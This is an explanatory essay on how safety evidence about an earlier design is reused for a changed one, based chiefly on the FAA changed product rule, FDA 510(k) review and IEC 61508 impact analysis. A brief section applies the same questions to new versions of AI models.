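# When evidence about an earlier design covers a changed one: certification rules in aviation, medical devices and functional safety, and their use for AI model versions

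## How safety evidence is carried from one design to the next

In safety certification, the maker of a product uses tests, analyses and records to show an authority that the product meets set requirements before people rely on it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices. Makers of the electronic systems that shut down a reactor or a chemical plant in an emergency commonly follow an international standard, IEC 61508. Most products in each of these fields are altered versions of something already accepted, so somebody has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies and what the maker must show again. Developers of AI models face the same decision whenever they release a new version of a model they have already tested.

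Here, the baseline is the earlier, accepted design. A derivative is a design made by changing the baseline and approved partly on the baseline's evidence.

### Why makers seldom start again

Until the early 1940s, American aviation rules required a manufacturer that fitted a different engine to an approved aircraft to apply for a new type certificate (the authority's approval of a design) and meet whatever standards were then in force. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), this was not an unreasonable burden, because standards hardly changed between one application and the next. Then technology and standards both began to change quickly, and the FAA's predecessor agency started to require a new certificate only for quite extensive changes. By 2000, completely new designs had become rarer, partly because, according to the FAA, modern aircraft were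 enormously expensive to develop. Some aircraft still in production had evolved from models certificated 25 years earlier.

The same preference appears with medical devices. The maker of a high-risk device normally applies for premarket approval, which requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device that resembles one already on the market can use the 510(k) procedure, named after a section of the statute. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that this review compares the new device with the existing one. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) counts 3,820 fee-paying 510(k) submissions in fiscal year 2024, against 24 full applications, the category that includes premarket approval. Part of that gap exists because few devices are dangerous enough to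 need premarket approval.

For fiscal year 2027, the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists a standard fee of $28,653 for a 510(k) and $636,732 for premarket approval. Congress sets the smaller fee as a percentage of the larger, so their ratio is a poor guide to the difference in effort, and neither figure includes what the maker spends on tests and trials. The FDA also argues that reviewing every device as if it were high-risk would delay patients' access and pull staff away from the devices that are risky or novel. The comparative route still takes substantial work, as the average 510(k) submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages.

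### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the reasoning behind the approval of a derivative goes roughly like this:

1. An authority examined the baseline and found it acceptable.
2. The maker has described the change completely.
3. The effects of the change stay within a known area of the product.
4. Outside that area, the parts and the conditions they work under are the same as before.
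5. The maker has shown afresh that the area itself is safe.

Therefore the derivative is acceptable.

The FAA's guidance *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) gives the example of a manufacturer that lengthens an airliner to carry more passengers. For premise 1, the manufacturer has to name one specific configuration as the baseline, rather than a family of aircraft. The premise is about a past finding, which can be mistaken. If the original investigation missed a fault in the tail, both the fault and the approval carry over to the lengthened airliner.

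Premise 2 covers the new section of fuselage and the changes that follow from it. The longer aircraft is heavier and may need more thrust, and the FAA treats all of this as one group of related changes. If the manufacturer modernises the flight deck at the same time, that is normally a separate change, because carrying more people doesn't require new avionics.

Premise 3 requires more than a drawing of the new parts. A longer cabin changes how passengers get out in an emergency and what forces act on them in a crash landing. So even if every seat and fitting stays the same, the cabin interior belongs to the affected area, meaning the parts and characteristics for which the manufacturer must show compliance again.

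Premise 4 adds to premise 3 because a new use, as well as a design change, can disturb the rest of the product, and makers often change a product in order to use it differently. The FAA's examples of changes that invalidate the assumptions behind the original certification include moving an aircraft from land to water operations and flying it outside the limits it was designed for. Much of the old hardware may remain after such a change, but the old test results describe conditions that no longer hold.

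Premise 5 is ordinary certification work on a smaller scale, with the added duty of testing the places where changed parts meet unchanged ones.

Most of the difficulty is in premises 3 and 4. Together they form the assumption of locality of change, which is that a change affects only an identifiable part of the product, so evidence about the rest stays valid. Both premises are claims that an effect is absent. Testing the affected area can reveal a fault there, but not an effect elsewhere that nobody thought to look for. The FAA lets an applicant leave an area under its existing requirements only if the applicant provides an acceptable justification that the change does not affect it.

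The surest way to prove that nothing else has changed is to repeat every test, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. For many complex systems, an investigation proving that conditions are unchanged would amount to repeating the full demonstration, according to the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), a set of recommendations to the FAA that the agency has not adopted as policy. In practice, engineers rely instead on outside knowledge of how effects travel, such as how a load passes through a structure or which circuits share a power supply. Without such knowledge, the argument has little support.

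When a change affects nearly the whole product, almost no evidence can be carried over. Under US law, the maker must apply for a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance" (eCFR, *Changes requiring a new type certificate*).

Before the 2000 amendment, according to the FAA, an applicant had to show that the whole altered product complied, but could rely on the original evidence wherever the change had not invalidated it. A 2012 amendment reworded what the applicant must show to comply, from the "changed product" to the "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) presents the new wording as matching what the agency already did. Under either wording, how much of the original evidence an applicant can reuse depends on a judgement about how far the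 effects of the change extend.

Engineers in defence, rail and several other industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Because the argument applies to a particular system, use and setting, engineers have to re-examine the case when any of the three changes.

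### Three ways of using a baseline

The five premises fit aviation best, because aviation authorities make their findings area by area and regulation by regulation. A manufacturer can therefore keep some findings and redo others. The changed product rule, the US regulation on altered aircraft designs, is largely a procedure for deciding which to keep. Reusing findings this way fails when a change affects a part of the design that the engineers had classed as unaffected.

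Under the 510(k) procedure, the FDA compares one whole device with another. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent", which in effect means as safe and effective as the predicate. The two may have no parts in common and may differ throughout the design, so it matters less here whether the changes are local. The strength of the conclusion depends on whether the maker has listed every difference that affects safety, and on whether the predicate was itself safe and effective enough to be on the market.

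IEC 61508 allows a different argument, that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its record in operation shows it is fit for a safety function. An assessor counts the hours a component has run, or the number of times it has had to act, and how often it failed. The assessor uses these counts to estimate, for instance, the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when its safety function is called on. The assessor doesn't need to know how the component works inside, but the record applies only to that component in the conditions where it ran. Premise 2 is reduced to the claim that nothing has changed, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

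*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) observes that experience with earlier software-based systems transfers properly when the systems are nominally identical and run in identical environments, but that this is often hard to demonstrate. For example, a manufacturer may offer years of data on similar protection systems from several industries, but the assessor may find that those industries use them in significantly different ways.

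The approaches can also mix. When a nuclear plant replaces one custom-built protection system with another, the job and the surroundings stay the same but the software is new. The old system's record is then evidence about the new one only if the assessor also believes that the replacement is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues find versions of this belief in the 510(k) procedure and in French railway law, which requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was before. They were surprised that nobody seemed to have stated such notions formally, or worked out how confident an assessor must be that the new system is no worse before the old record supports a claim about it.

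### Old evidence and old standards

Discussions of derivative designs often confuse two permissions that regulators grant separately. One is to keep old evidence, which means a test or analysis of the baseline design still counts for the derivative. The other is to keep old standards, which means the regulator judges the derivative by rules from an earlier date, even though stricter ones now exist.

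The second permission matters because authorities continually amend airworthiness standards (Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, 2024). Every approved aircraft has a certification basis, a list of the regulations that its design must meet, each at a stated amendment. By default, the current rule, in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the standards in force on the date of application. It allows earlier standards if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant", if the change does not affect the area in question, or if complying with the newer standard would be impractical or would not materially improve safety. Even then, the maker cannot use a standard older than the one in the baseline's certificate.

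Evidence and standards can combine in any of four ways:

| | Earlier standard | Current standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier evidence** | The change leaves an area alone, and the area keeps its old finding | Old test data are strong enough to satisfy the newer rule |
| **New evidence** | The maker tests an affected area again, against the older rule | The maker tests an affected area again, against the newer rule |

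The FAA counts an area of a changed aircraft as affected if it needs a new compliance finding, whatever the date of the standard. A recent aircraft that meets a decades-old regulation may therefore have been tested recently. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee would go further and write two separate triggers into the definition. An area would be affected if the change has invalidated the existing showing of compliance, or if an upgraded certification basis has brought in new requirements. The committee adds that a maker may sometimes use old data for the new showing, if the original tests left enough margin to cover the new conditions, but the area still counts as affected.

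Whether an old standard is good enough is a policy question, separate from the factual question of whether old evidence, such as a twenty-year-old load test, is still accurate for the product. The FAA treated it as a policy question in 2000. It argued that imposing later standards on areas a change does not affect could be unreasonably costly, and could even make the aircraft less safe, because redesign brings unforeseen problems. The agency saw little sense in altering a well-understood design with a good service record merely to satisfy a new rule, unless regulators had written the rule to fix a deficiency in that very design. The opposing concern, held in several countries, was that makers of changed aircraft had an unfair advantage over competitors whose new designs had to meet every current rule.

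### What changes between versions of an AI model

A model version is one released state of an AI model. Its main part is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the network produces the outputs its developers want. The developer usually also places written instructions ahead of each conversation, connects the model to tools such as web search or a program that runs code, and adds filters that block certain requests and answers. Any of these, including the weights, can differ from one version to the next.

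| What the developer changes | Effect on the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model, trained anew | Replaces all of them | A larger successor with a different internal structure |
| Further training of the existing model | Adjusts some or all of them | Extra training on when to refuse a request |
| System instructions | None | A new paragraph on how to answer medical questions |
| Tools | None | Permission to read and send email |
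| Filters | None | A stricter threshold for blocking answers about weapons |

A release's name is not a reliable guide to how much the design has changed. In aviation, the FAA warns applicants that whether a change is significant does not depend on whether the model designation changes. An AI developer can likewise release new weights under an existing product name.

Filters come closest to the separable component that the premises require, because they sit outside the network and engineers can test them separately. But a looser filter lets through answers that the network could always have produced and that the stricter filter blocked in earlier tests of the complete system.

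When a developer changes only a model's instructions or tools, it can state the change exactly and show that the weights are identical to the baseline's. This appears to partly support premises 2 and 3, but the instructions affect every answer the model gives, so no part of its behaviour is obviously unchanged. Adding a tool changes the conditions of use, which are the subject of premise 4. For example, a model that can only draft emails might show a misleading draft on a screen, while the same weights with permission to send email could deliver that draft to a customer.

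When the weights themselves change, the developer can list every adjustment exactly. An engineer could use an equally complete description of a change to an aircraft to decide where to start looking, but a developer can learn almost nothing from a list of several billion small adjustments about which behaviours are different. Further training on one task can also alter a model's behaviour on others that seem unrelated to it.

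## How aviation rules classify a design change

The changed product rule consists of two sections of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Section 21.19 determines whether the maker of a changed aircraft must apply for a new type certificate. If not, section 21.101 determines which standards the changed aircraft must meet. Both sections are short and general, so applicants mostly work from the FAA's 2016 eight-step guidance. They may propose another way of complying, but if they use the guidance, they must follow all of it.

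The procedure sorts changes into four classes, shown here with examples from an airliner's engines.

| Class | Test | Consequence | Engine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on airworthiness | Existing standards remain | Like-for-like replacement of a small fitting |
| Major, not significant | An appreciable effect, but no trigger for "significant" | Existing standards may remain if the FAA finds them adequate | A different engine in the same position, with less than 10% more thrust |
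| Significant | The general configuration, principles of construction or certification assumptions no longer hold | Current standards for the change and the areas it affects, with exceptions | Over 10% more thrust, or a clearly wider engine housing |
| Substantial | Compliance needs a substantially complete new investigation | New type certificate, and current standards for the whole aircraft | A different number of engines, or engines in a different place |

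### A re-engined airliner, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the engines of a twin-engine airliner with more efficient ones, mounted in the same places under the wings. The new engines have larger fans, weigh more and produce 6 percent more thrust. Some years earlier, the manufacturer had raised the aircraft's thrust by 5 percent without updating any of the standards the aircraft was certified to.

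This is clearly not a minor change. The FAA committee's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) examines similar cases, in which heavier engines with larger fans change the aircraft's loads, its flight characteristics and how its structure flexes in the airflow. The engines also need new pylons, the struts that attach them to the wings.

In step 1, the manufacturer identifies the configuration it is changing and describes the change, along with any earlier changes whose effects add to it. In the FAA's example, an aircraft's weight has already increased by 4 percent and then 3 percent, so the manufacturer must treat a further 5 percent increase as one of about 12 percent. By the same method, the new engines bring the airliner's total thrust increase to about 11 percent. The manufacturer includes only changes made since it last updated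 the standards for the affected area.

Step 2 applies section 21.19, which requires a new type certificate if a change is substantial. The FAA considers a change substantial if the models and methods behind the earlier findings could not be used to argue that the changed design complies because it is similar. Its examples include going from four engines to two, or moving the engines from the wings to the body. The re-engined airliner keeps two engines in the same places, so it doesn't need a new type certificate.

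At step 3 the manufacturer can end the classification by agreeing to meet current standards for the change and everything it affects. If it wants to keep some older standards, it groups related changes at step 4. The engines, pylons and added weight form one group. The FAA judges the significance of each group separately.

Step 5 settles whether the change is significant. The rule has two automatic triggers:

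- **The aircraft does not retain its general configuration or its principles of construction.** Converting a passenger aircraft to carry cargo alters the general configuration. Replacing metal with composite in the primary structure alters the principles of construction.
- **The assumptions used to certify the baseline are no longer valid.** The FAA's examples include reducing the number of pilots and raising the maximum altitude.

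The FAA also places many engine changes under the second trigger. A thrust increase of more than 10 percent has a marked effect on performance and flying qualities, and so does an appreciably wider engine housing for a larger fan. The re-engined airliner is therefore significant on both counts. Fitting the same engines could have been "not significant" without the earlier thrust increase and with a housing of nearly the old size.

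In step 6, the manufacturer lists the affected areas and proposes a standard for each. The committee recommends identifying these areas by sorting every part of the aircraft into four categories. Steps 7 and 8 cover exceptions and whether the result is adequate.

### Keeping older standards after a significant change

One re-engining case in the committee's 2026 addendum applies the exception for unaffected areas. The rules on fire extinguishers and cargo compartments stay at older amendments because the new engines do not affect those areas.

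Two more exceptions cover areas that the change does affect. One applies if meeting the current standard would not contribute materially to safety. In an FAA example, adding winglets to an aircraft also introduces new fuel tank fasteners with sealed caps, which exceed the older lightning protection standard but fall short of the current one. The FAA can accept these fasteners if the applicant shows that full compliance would add little to safety.

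The other exception applies when meeting the current standard would be impractical, meaning that it would make the aircraft safer but at a cost out of proportion to the gain. The manufacturer can count the cost of redesign and of proving compliance, but not the cost of revising drawings, and it can't use its small size as an argument. The FAA concedes that clear criteria for impracticality are difficult to specify.

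A standard may apply to only part of a change. In another of the committee's re-engining cases, the newly developed engine controls meet the latest system safety rule. The manufacturer seeks an exception for existing systems that it has adapted to the new engines, because the adaptations add no capability and the newer rule would not improve safety enough to justify applying it.

The FAA sometimes grants an exception on the condition that the aircraft has design features that put it above its old standard but below the current one. It did this for years without naming the practice in its guidance. In 2019, an international review of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control system recommended that the FAA define these "additional design requirements and conditions". The 2026 addendum proposes that the certification basis record them, and that the exception become invalid if a later change reduces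 the protection they give.

In 2024 Congress directed the FAA to propose a rule requiring public notice and comment before it approves an impracticality exception. The committee recommends posting the proposals on an FAA website and letting the agency skip this step when it expects comments to add nothing new. It recommends no public comment for exceptions based on immaterial safety benefit. The two exceptions are not clearly distinct, and foreign authorities have joined the FAA in proposing to merge them. While they remain separate, an applicant has some incentive to argue that the benefit is immaterial rather than that compliance is impractical.

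In Step 8, which applies to both significant and not significant changes, the FAA checks whether the proposed standards are adequate for the change and can require later ones if they aren't. If an applicant adds a flight-critical electronic display to an aircraft whose old standards don't cover lightning or strong radio fields, the FAA requires compliance with the current rules on both, even though the change is not significant. If no existing standard covers a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

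Which standards count as current can also change while the manufacturer is still working. An application to change a large airliner is valid for five years. In the committee's example, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and aims for approval in December 2027, so it works to the airliner standards as they stood after amendment 148. When approval slips to December 2029, the effective application date becomes February 2025. Four more amendments then apply to the new engines and the areas they affect, unless the manufacturer obtains exceptions.

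### How current standards became the default

Before 2000, the rule required later standards for a changed component only if the FAA found both that the component was new or almost completely redesigned and that the standards in the original certificate were inadequate for it. The FAA's 1997 proposal reversed this by making current standards the default. The FAA reasoned that the rule then no longer needed an explicit provision about adequacy.

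The 2000 rule made compliance with current standards the default, with exceptions. It also requires the FAA to consider each change together with all previous relevant design changes, which makes it harder to avoid those standards by dividing a large change into small ones. Under FAA guidance, an applicant planning a larger change in stages should declare every stage in the first application, and the agency can reconsider its classification if it later finds that separate applications belong together.

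The 2012 rewording left the four classes in place, but it made the boundary of the affected area part of the basic requirement.

According to the committee's 2026 addendum, dropping the adequacy provision led people to read a finding of "not significant" as permission to return every standard to the level in the baseline's certificate. The committee says nobody had intended this. Step 8 of the guidance supplies the missing adequacy check, and the committee wants it in the regulation as well, with wording that allows earlier amendments only if they are not inadequate.

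### Should newer standards make a change significant?

That wording is part of a larger proposal by the FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to remove later amendments to the regulations from the test for significance. This would resolve a conflict between the rule and its guidance. Section 21.101 has the FAA judge significance in the context of earlier design changes and "all related revisions to the applicable regulations". Under the guidance, however, the importance of a later amendment is not a reason to classify a change as significant.

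The International Authorities Working Group, which the FAA and other leading aviation authorities set up to review the rule, takes the opposite view. It argues that if regulators have tightened a standard and a change affects the area it covers, the assumptions behind the original approval may no longer be valid. Its examples are a new wing designed after regulators tightened the fuel tank safety rules, and new avionics designed after they revised the rules on alerting the crew.

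The committee replies that it knows of no case in which a later amendment alone made a change significant. This is weak evidence, because the guidance does not allow a change to be classified as significant on that basis. The committee's argument about consequences is better. If one important amendment could make the whole change significant, newer versions of every other standard for the affected area would also apply, regardless of their importance. A manufacturer might abandon a safety improvement to an old aircraft rather than pay to meet them all. The FAA also has other powers to impose an important standard, including retroactive rules. Under the committee's proposal, the pressure to adopt newer standards after a modest change would come mainly from the FAA's case-by-case judgement of adequacy.

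The committee also wants to redefine "assumptions used for certification". The current definition refers to the evaluations and decisions that led to approval of the baseline's characteristics, with examples ranging from structure to pilot training. The committee found this definition hard to apply consistently, and believes some people see it as a "wild card" for calling a change significant.

In the proposed definition, the assumptions are the conditions under which the maker showed compliance, such as the aircraft's configuration, system architecture, operating environment and intended use. A change invalidates them if it creates or alters hazards so much that the maker cannot reuse the original compliance approach, for example because the change requires new test methods. Replacing mechanical controls with electronic ones or flying the aircraft without a pilot could invalidate the assumptions.

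Under this definition, the method of testing matters more than the amount. A manufacturer might have to repeat many flight tests on the re-engined airliner without needing any new kind of test. Read literally, the definition might not make re-engining a significant change, although the current guidance does and the committee treats it as significant in its own cases. Applicants would still depend on the official examples to know which changes are significant.

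One of the new examples, for helicopters, classifies avionics and flight deck software updates as not significant if they do not affect the crew's interface or need new verification methods. The stated reason is that software changes "generally" introduce no new hazards for the aircraft as a whole. That may be true of most updates, but it is not evidence about a particular update.

### An anchor for accumulated change

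The count of accumulated changes used to judge whether a change is significant restarts when the manufacturer updates the standards for an area. The starting point for judging whether a design needs a new type certificate is disputed. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee reported in 2024 that applicants have historically compared a proposed design with the baseline. If the baseline moves forward with each change, a manufacturer can end up far from the original aircraft without making any single substantial change. Medical devices can move away from an original design in a similar way through a chain of predicates.

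The working group's answer is the "reference type design", which stays fixed when the baseline changes. The authorities hold that section 21.19 was always meant to compare a design with the original aircraft, or with a later version that had been through a complete investigation. In their view, the safety benefit comes from showing that the entire aircraft meets later standards, including those for hazards recognised since the original approval. They therefore insisted that a manufacturer could not establish a new reference type design while any part of the aircraft relied on an exception.

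The committee was "generally not in favor" of an anchor separate from the baseline. It argued that the authorities' version would discourage manufacturers from making changes that need a complete investigation. It also argued that allowing only one anchor per product family would obstruct development, since manufacturers often develop families in several branches. Its 2024 alternative allowed several anchors under one type certificate and let an anchor keep some older standards if the design met the safety objectives of the latest ones.

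The 2026 addendum allows several anchors to coexist, but each must meet a single amendment level throughout, without reverting to earlier standards. Special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety are still available, as they are for a new aircraft. In exchange, the manufacturer can use the standards in force when it first applied, even if the project overruns and the change itself has to meet later ones. The delayed airliner described above could become an anchor at amendment 148 while its new engine controls met amendment 152. The FAA would then assess later changes against the re-engined aircraft.

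For an anchor of this kind, the manufacturer has shown that the whole aircraft meets a single set of standards, but those standards may be old. In one of the committee's cases, a manufacturer applies in 2016, wins approval in 2023 and brings the last three areas into compliance only after that. By the time the aircraft becomes an anchor, the standards are at least seven years old.

### How much change is substantial?

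An anchor is useful only with a measure of distance from it. The committee's 2024 report proposes that a changed airliner should need a new type certificate if it meets at least three of five criteria:

- a different main layout or overall construction, such as a low wing in place of a high one, or composite in place of metal throughout;
- a large structural change, such as a change of more than 40 percent in fuselage length or 30 percent in wing area;
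- accumulated changes that extensively alter either the architecture of critical systems or the crew's interface with the aircraft;
- engines that work on a different principle;
- a change of more than 45 percent in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

The re-engined airliner meets none of these. Even if its thrust doubled, that alone would satisfy only one.

The committee cites past projects to show that thrust and weight are poor measures by themselves. Airbus's single-aisle airliners gained about 30 percent in weight and thrust with little change beyond a longer fuselage, and the Cessna 560XL gained up to 87 percent over its original certificate. Neither led to a substantially complete investigation. The cases show that the same percentage can mean different amounts of redesign. Supporters of an anchor would still question whether the authorities were right to forgo a complete investigation,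 which the cases don't establish.

The proposed three-criteria test also conflicts with the existing examples. The FAA's guidance treats a change in the number of engines as substantial by itself, and the 2026 addendum repeats the example of going from four wing-mounted engines to two. But the 2024 report compares the four-engine Airbus A340 with the twin-engine A330 and finds that the difference meets only one criterion, because the two share an airframe and system architectures. That change would therefore not need a new certificate under the proposed test.

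The proposed exemptions would further weaken the limit on cumulative change. The committee would exempt changes needed to maintain compliance with noise, emissions and fuel efficiency rules, so a manufacturer that replaced an airliner's engines for that reason might avoid section 21.19 however much the design had already changed. Applications made within five years of the new rule would also be exempt. For aircraft already past the threshold, characteristics such as thrust, weight and wing area could increase by another 10 percent. A final exemption covers "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA", and the proposed text places no limit on it.

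No member voted against the 2026 addendum. Of the 23 voting members, 16 concurred with it as written and six concurred with comments or exceptions, including Boeing, Bombardier and the regional aircraft maker ATR. Piper did not return a ballot. Every voting member represented an aerospace company or a trade association, so the result mainly shows agreement within the industry. The foreign authorities that had pressed for the anchor took part as observers and did not vote.

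## How engineers determine what a change affects

In step 6 of the FAA's procedure, the manufacturer lists the areas that a change affects. Any area it leaves off the list keeps its old standards and evidence, so at this step the manufacturer has to justify its assumption that the change's effects are local.

The FAA's current guidance lists six yes-or-no questions about each area, and a yes to any of them means the area is affected. Some are easy to answer, such as whether the area differs from the baseline. It is harder to answer whether the change has invalidated the area's existing compliance, because an engineer can hardly do so without already knowing how far the change reaches.

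Under the guidance, functional effects count as much as physical ones. Adding winglets, for example, increases the bending load at the root of the wing. The wing box, the main load-bearing structure inside the wing, is affected because it carries more load, even if it is strong enough to need no modification. The guidance also allows parts of an affected area to be treated as unaffected. A new fitting on a passenger seat affects the seat's structure but not the flammability of its fabric, so the earlier fire test remains valid.

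### Four categories and a default

The FAA Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee says the boundary of the affected area has long been one of the most disputed parts of the rule. In July 2026, the committee proposed that applicants break the aircraft down and put every component, function and characteristic into one of four categories. Its main example is an airliner fitted with a wing that has a new aerodynamic profile.

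| Category | Meaning | New-wing example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly affected | The manufacturer changes it on purpose | The wing |
| Indirectly affected | It stays the same, but the conditions it works under have clearly changed | The fuselage structure that the wing attaches to |
| Undetermined | Engineers cannot yet tell whether its conditions have changed | The fuselage well forward or aft of the attachments |
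| Unaffected | Its conditions are the same as before | Any of that fuselage structure that an investigation clears |

The manufacturer must settle the status of every undetermined area before its certification plan is final. An area counts as unaffected if the manufacturer proves that conditions there match the baseline's and the FAA agrees. If the manufacturer doesn't investigate, or the results are inconclusive, the area counts as indirectly affected and needs a new demonstration of compliance. ARP4754B, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, also sorts elements into four groups. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* lists them as new, modified, affected, and unmodified and unaffected, with no group for elements whose status is still unknown.

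The default only helps with areas that someone has doubts about. An engineer who is wrongly confident that a change cannot affect a component will class it as unaffected from the start. The manufacturer must still justify that classification to the FAA, but the draft does not prescribe an investigation.

The International Authorities Working Group rejected the committee's 2024 version of the method because it let applicants weigh practicality while drawing the boundary of the affected area. The committee now agrees that engineers should first draw the boundary on technical grounds alone. If a manufacturer finds the resulting work too expensive, it can then apply for an exception, which at least leaves a record that the area is affected and that the FAA accepted an older standard for it. Drawing the boundary too tightly can also hurt manufacturers, because an indirect effect discovered late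 in a project forces them to extend the compliance work when delays cost the most.

### Finding where a new wing's effects end

A new wing will change the loads at the points where it attaches to the fuselage. Engineers have to determine whether it also changes the loads farther along the fuselage.

The committee suggests two ways of doing this. In a finite element model, a computer divides the structure into many small pieces and calculates how load passes between them. In a flight survey, engineers fix strain gauges along the fuselage to measure how much the structure deforms while pilots fly a set of manoeuvres. The engineers then compare the readings with those from the baseline aircraft.

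If the readings from the aft fuselage are identical, that structure is unaffected, and the edge of the affected area lies between it and the wing. If they differ, the engineers reclassify the structure as indirectly affected and check further from the wing. They repeat this forward and aft until they find no difference.

The committee's draft gives no tolerance for "identical", but two flights of the same aircraft never produce exactly the same readings, so an engineer would have to decide how small a difference can be ignored. Stopping at the first gauge that matches would also be a mistake, because a stretch of matching readings could lie between two affected regions. A new wing changes the airflow reaching the tail, and loads on the tail pass forward into the aft fuselage. Strain readings are also evidence only about load, not about whether the aircraft handles differently. Handling is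 a characteristic of the whole aircraft, so it has no boundary between affected and unaffected parts.

In another of the committee's examples, a manufacturer replaces a helicopter's three-bladed main rotor with a four-bladed one and raises the maximum weight. It is unclear at first whether this changes the crew's workload. To find out, the manufacturer would probably need the same kind of evaluation it would use to show compliance, so the committee expects crew workload to be classed as affected.

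### Why old data does not make an area unaffected

Suppose a fuselage frame carried a load of at most 100 units on the baseline aircraft and passed a test at 150. After a change, the maximum load rises to 120. The old test covers the new load, and the committee's draft would let the manufacturer rely on it instead of testing another frame. The frame still counts as affected, because the original finding relied on both the test result and a maximum service load of 100, which is no longer correct. Engineers have to establish that the new maximum is 120 and check that a test at 150 leaves enough margin under the standard that now applies.

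Whether an area is classed as affected also determines which standard applies to it by default after a significant change. If spare strength were enough to make an area unaffected, the manufacturer of an old aircraft built stronger than required could avoid newer standards without asking for an exception. The FAA had told the committee that extrapolating from old data does not make an area unaffected.

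The committee's helicopter example breaks this rule. The main gearbox is unchanged but must transmit more torque because the helicopter is heavier, so an old test of how long it can run after losing its oil may no longer apply. If the new conditions fall within what that test covered, the committee classes the gearbox's performance as unaffected. It does the same for the strength of the airframe and for ground resonance, a potentially destructive vibration that can build up while a helicopter is on the ground. Under the committee's stated rule, and by the FAA's reasoning about the winglet, an area is affected if its loads have changed, and the old data may then be enough for the new demonstration. The FAA would need to resolve this conflict before adopting the text, since applicants are likely to copy the example.

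### Requirements that cover the whole aircraft

Engineers first draw a boundary around what a change affects by tracing changed conditions outward from the modified part. The committee would then have the manufacturer extend this boundary wherever a requirement concerns the safety of the whole aircraft.

For example, replacing a single cockpit display physically changes the display, its bracket and its wiring. But the system safety requirement is about how equipment failures could endanger the aircraft, and a display that fails or misleads the crew could make a hazard elsewhere more likely. The affected area therefore includes every system that contributes to the same failure, as well as older equipment in the same space that the new display might heat or shake.

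How far the boundary moves depends on the kind of harm:

- **Damage tolerance** is the ability of a structure to stay safe with a crack or other damage until an inspection finds it. If a manufacturer cuts a large cargo door into a fuselage, load that used to pass through the missing section goes around it, so engineers must include all the principal structural elements along the new load path.
- **Lightning protection** for the helicopter's new rotor extends from the blade tips along the whole path that the current takes, including old control rods and the straps that ground the rotor to the fuselage.
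- **Human factors** requirements apply to the whole flight deck. A software update that adds one alert could contradict existing alerts or overload the crew in an emergency.
- **Cybersecurity** assessments follow the route an attacker could take. A new wireless connection brings in every flight-critical component that shares a data network with it. AIA (2022), a report from the US aerospace trade association, treats this as an addition to the established impact analyses for systems, software and electronic hardware.

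The expansion has a limit. A manufacturer that replaces all the flight deck displays doesn't have to reassess the mechanism that moves the landing gear, because the gear plays no part in the displays' functions or in the hazards they could cause. But such limits are getting harder to find. The committee's 2024 report describes extensive integration of traditionally independent systems, and a failure can spread through each new connection.

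### Tracing a change through software

With software, engineers trace a change through documents and code. The IEC 61508 term for this is impact analysis, which means determining how a change to one function or component will affect others. The standard requires this analysis before anyone modifies a certified safety system, according to Rockwell Automation's *Validate the Project*, a manual for industrial safety controllers.

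Part 1 of the standard (IEC 61508-1) covers the life of the whole safety system, from the first study of hazards to its removal from service, and part 3 (IEC 61508-3) covers software. ABB's *Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?* describes how to assess changes to the systems that shut down industrial plants. A competent person or team assesses the change, and someone independent reviews the findings. If the change could affect safety, the engineers return to the earliest life-cycle phase it affects and start again from there. They might return only to the coding phase to correct a coding error, but a new chemical in the plant could take them back to the study of hazards.

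exida's *So What's an Impact Analysis*, from a consultancy that specialises in such systems, suggests questions to ask, including which modules the change affects and what other functions it might disturb. Engineers still need a way to answer them. Aviation has more detailed advice on this. Developers of airborne software normally follow a standard called DO-178C, and the FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), written for the previous edition, lists ten kinds of analysis. The agency replaced this order, titled *Software Approval Guidelines*, in 2018, but the list is still a good description of the work. It includes:

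- **traceability**, in which engineers follow the links from an altered requirement to the design, code and tests that depend on it;
- **data flow and control flow**, meaning which components receive values from the changed one and which ones it can set running;
- **memory and timing**, to confirm that enough storage and processor time remain;
- **the development environment**, because a new compiler (the tool that translates source code into a program the machine can run) may produce a different program from the same source code.

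The unaffected portion, meaning whatever the developer has not changed and these analyses do not show to be affected, keeps its existing approval. Under the FAA's rough warning levels, a change may harm safety if it leaves less than 5 percent of memory or 10 percent of processing time free, or if engineers have to redo more than half of the analysis of how components depend on one another. Counting the lines of altered code is not an acceptable way to decide whether a change is minor.

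After the analysis, developers do regression testing, rerunning earlier tests on the new version to check that what used to work still does. *Software Validation After a Change*, part of the FDA's guidance for device makers, warns that a seemingly small local change can significantly affect the whole system. It recommends regression testing to show that the change has not harmed "unchanged but vulnerable" parts of the software.

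Developers usually use the impact analysis to choose which tests to rerun, so if they overlook a connection, they are likely to skip the test that would have exposed it. Rerunning every test avoids this problem, and is often practical when a computer can run the tests unattended, but not when they involve flying an aircraft. Even a full rerun doesn't check behaviour that the existing tests don't cover.

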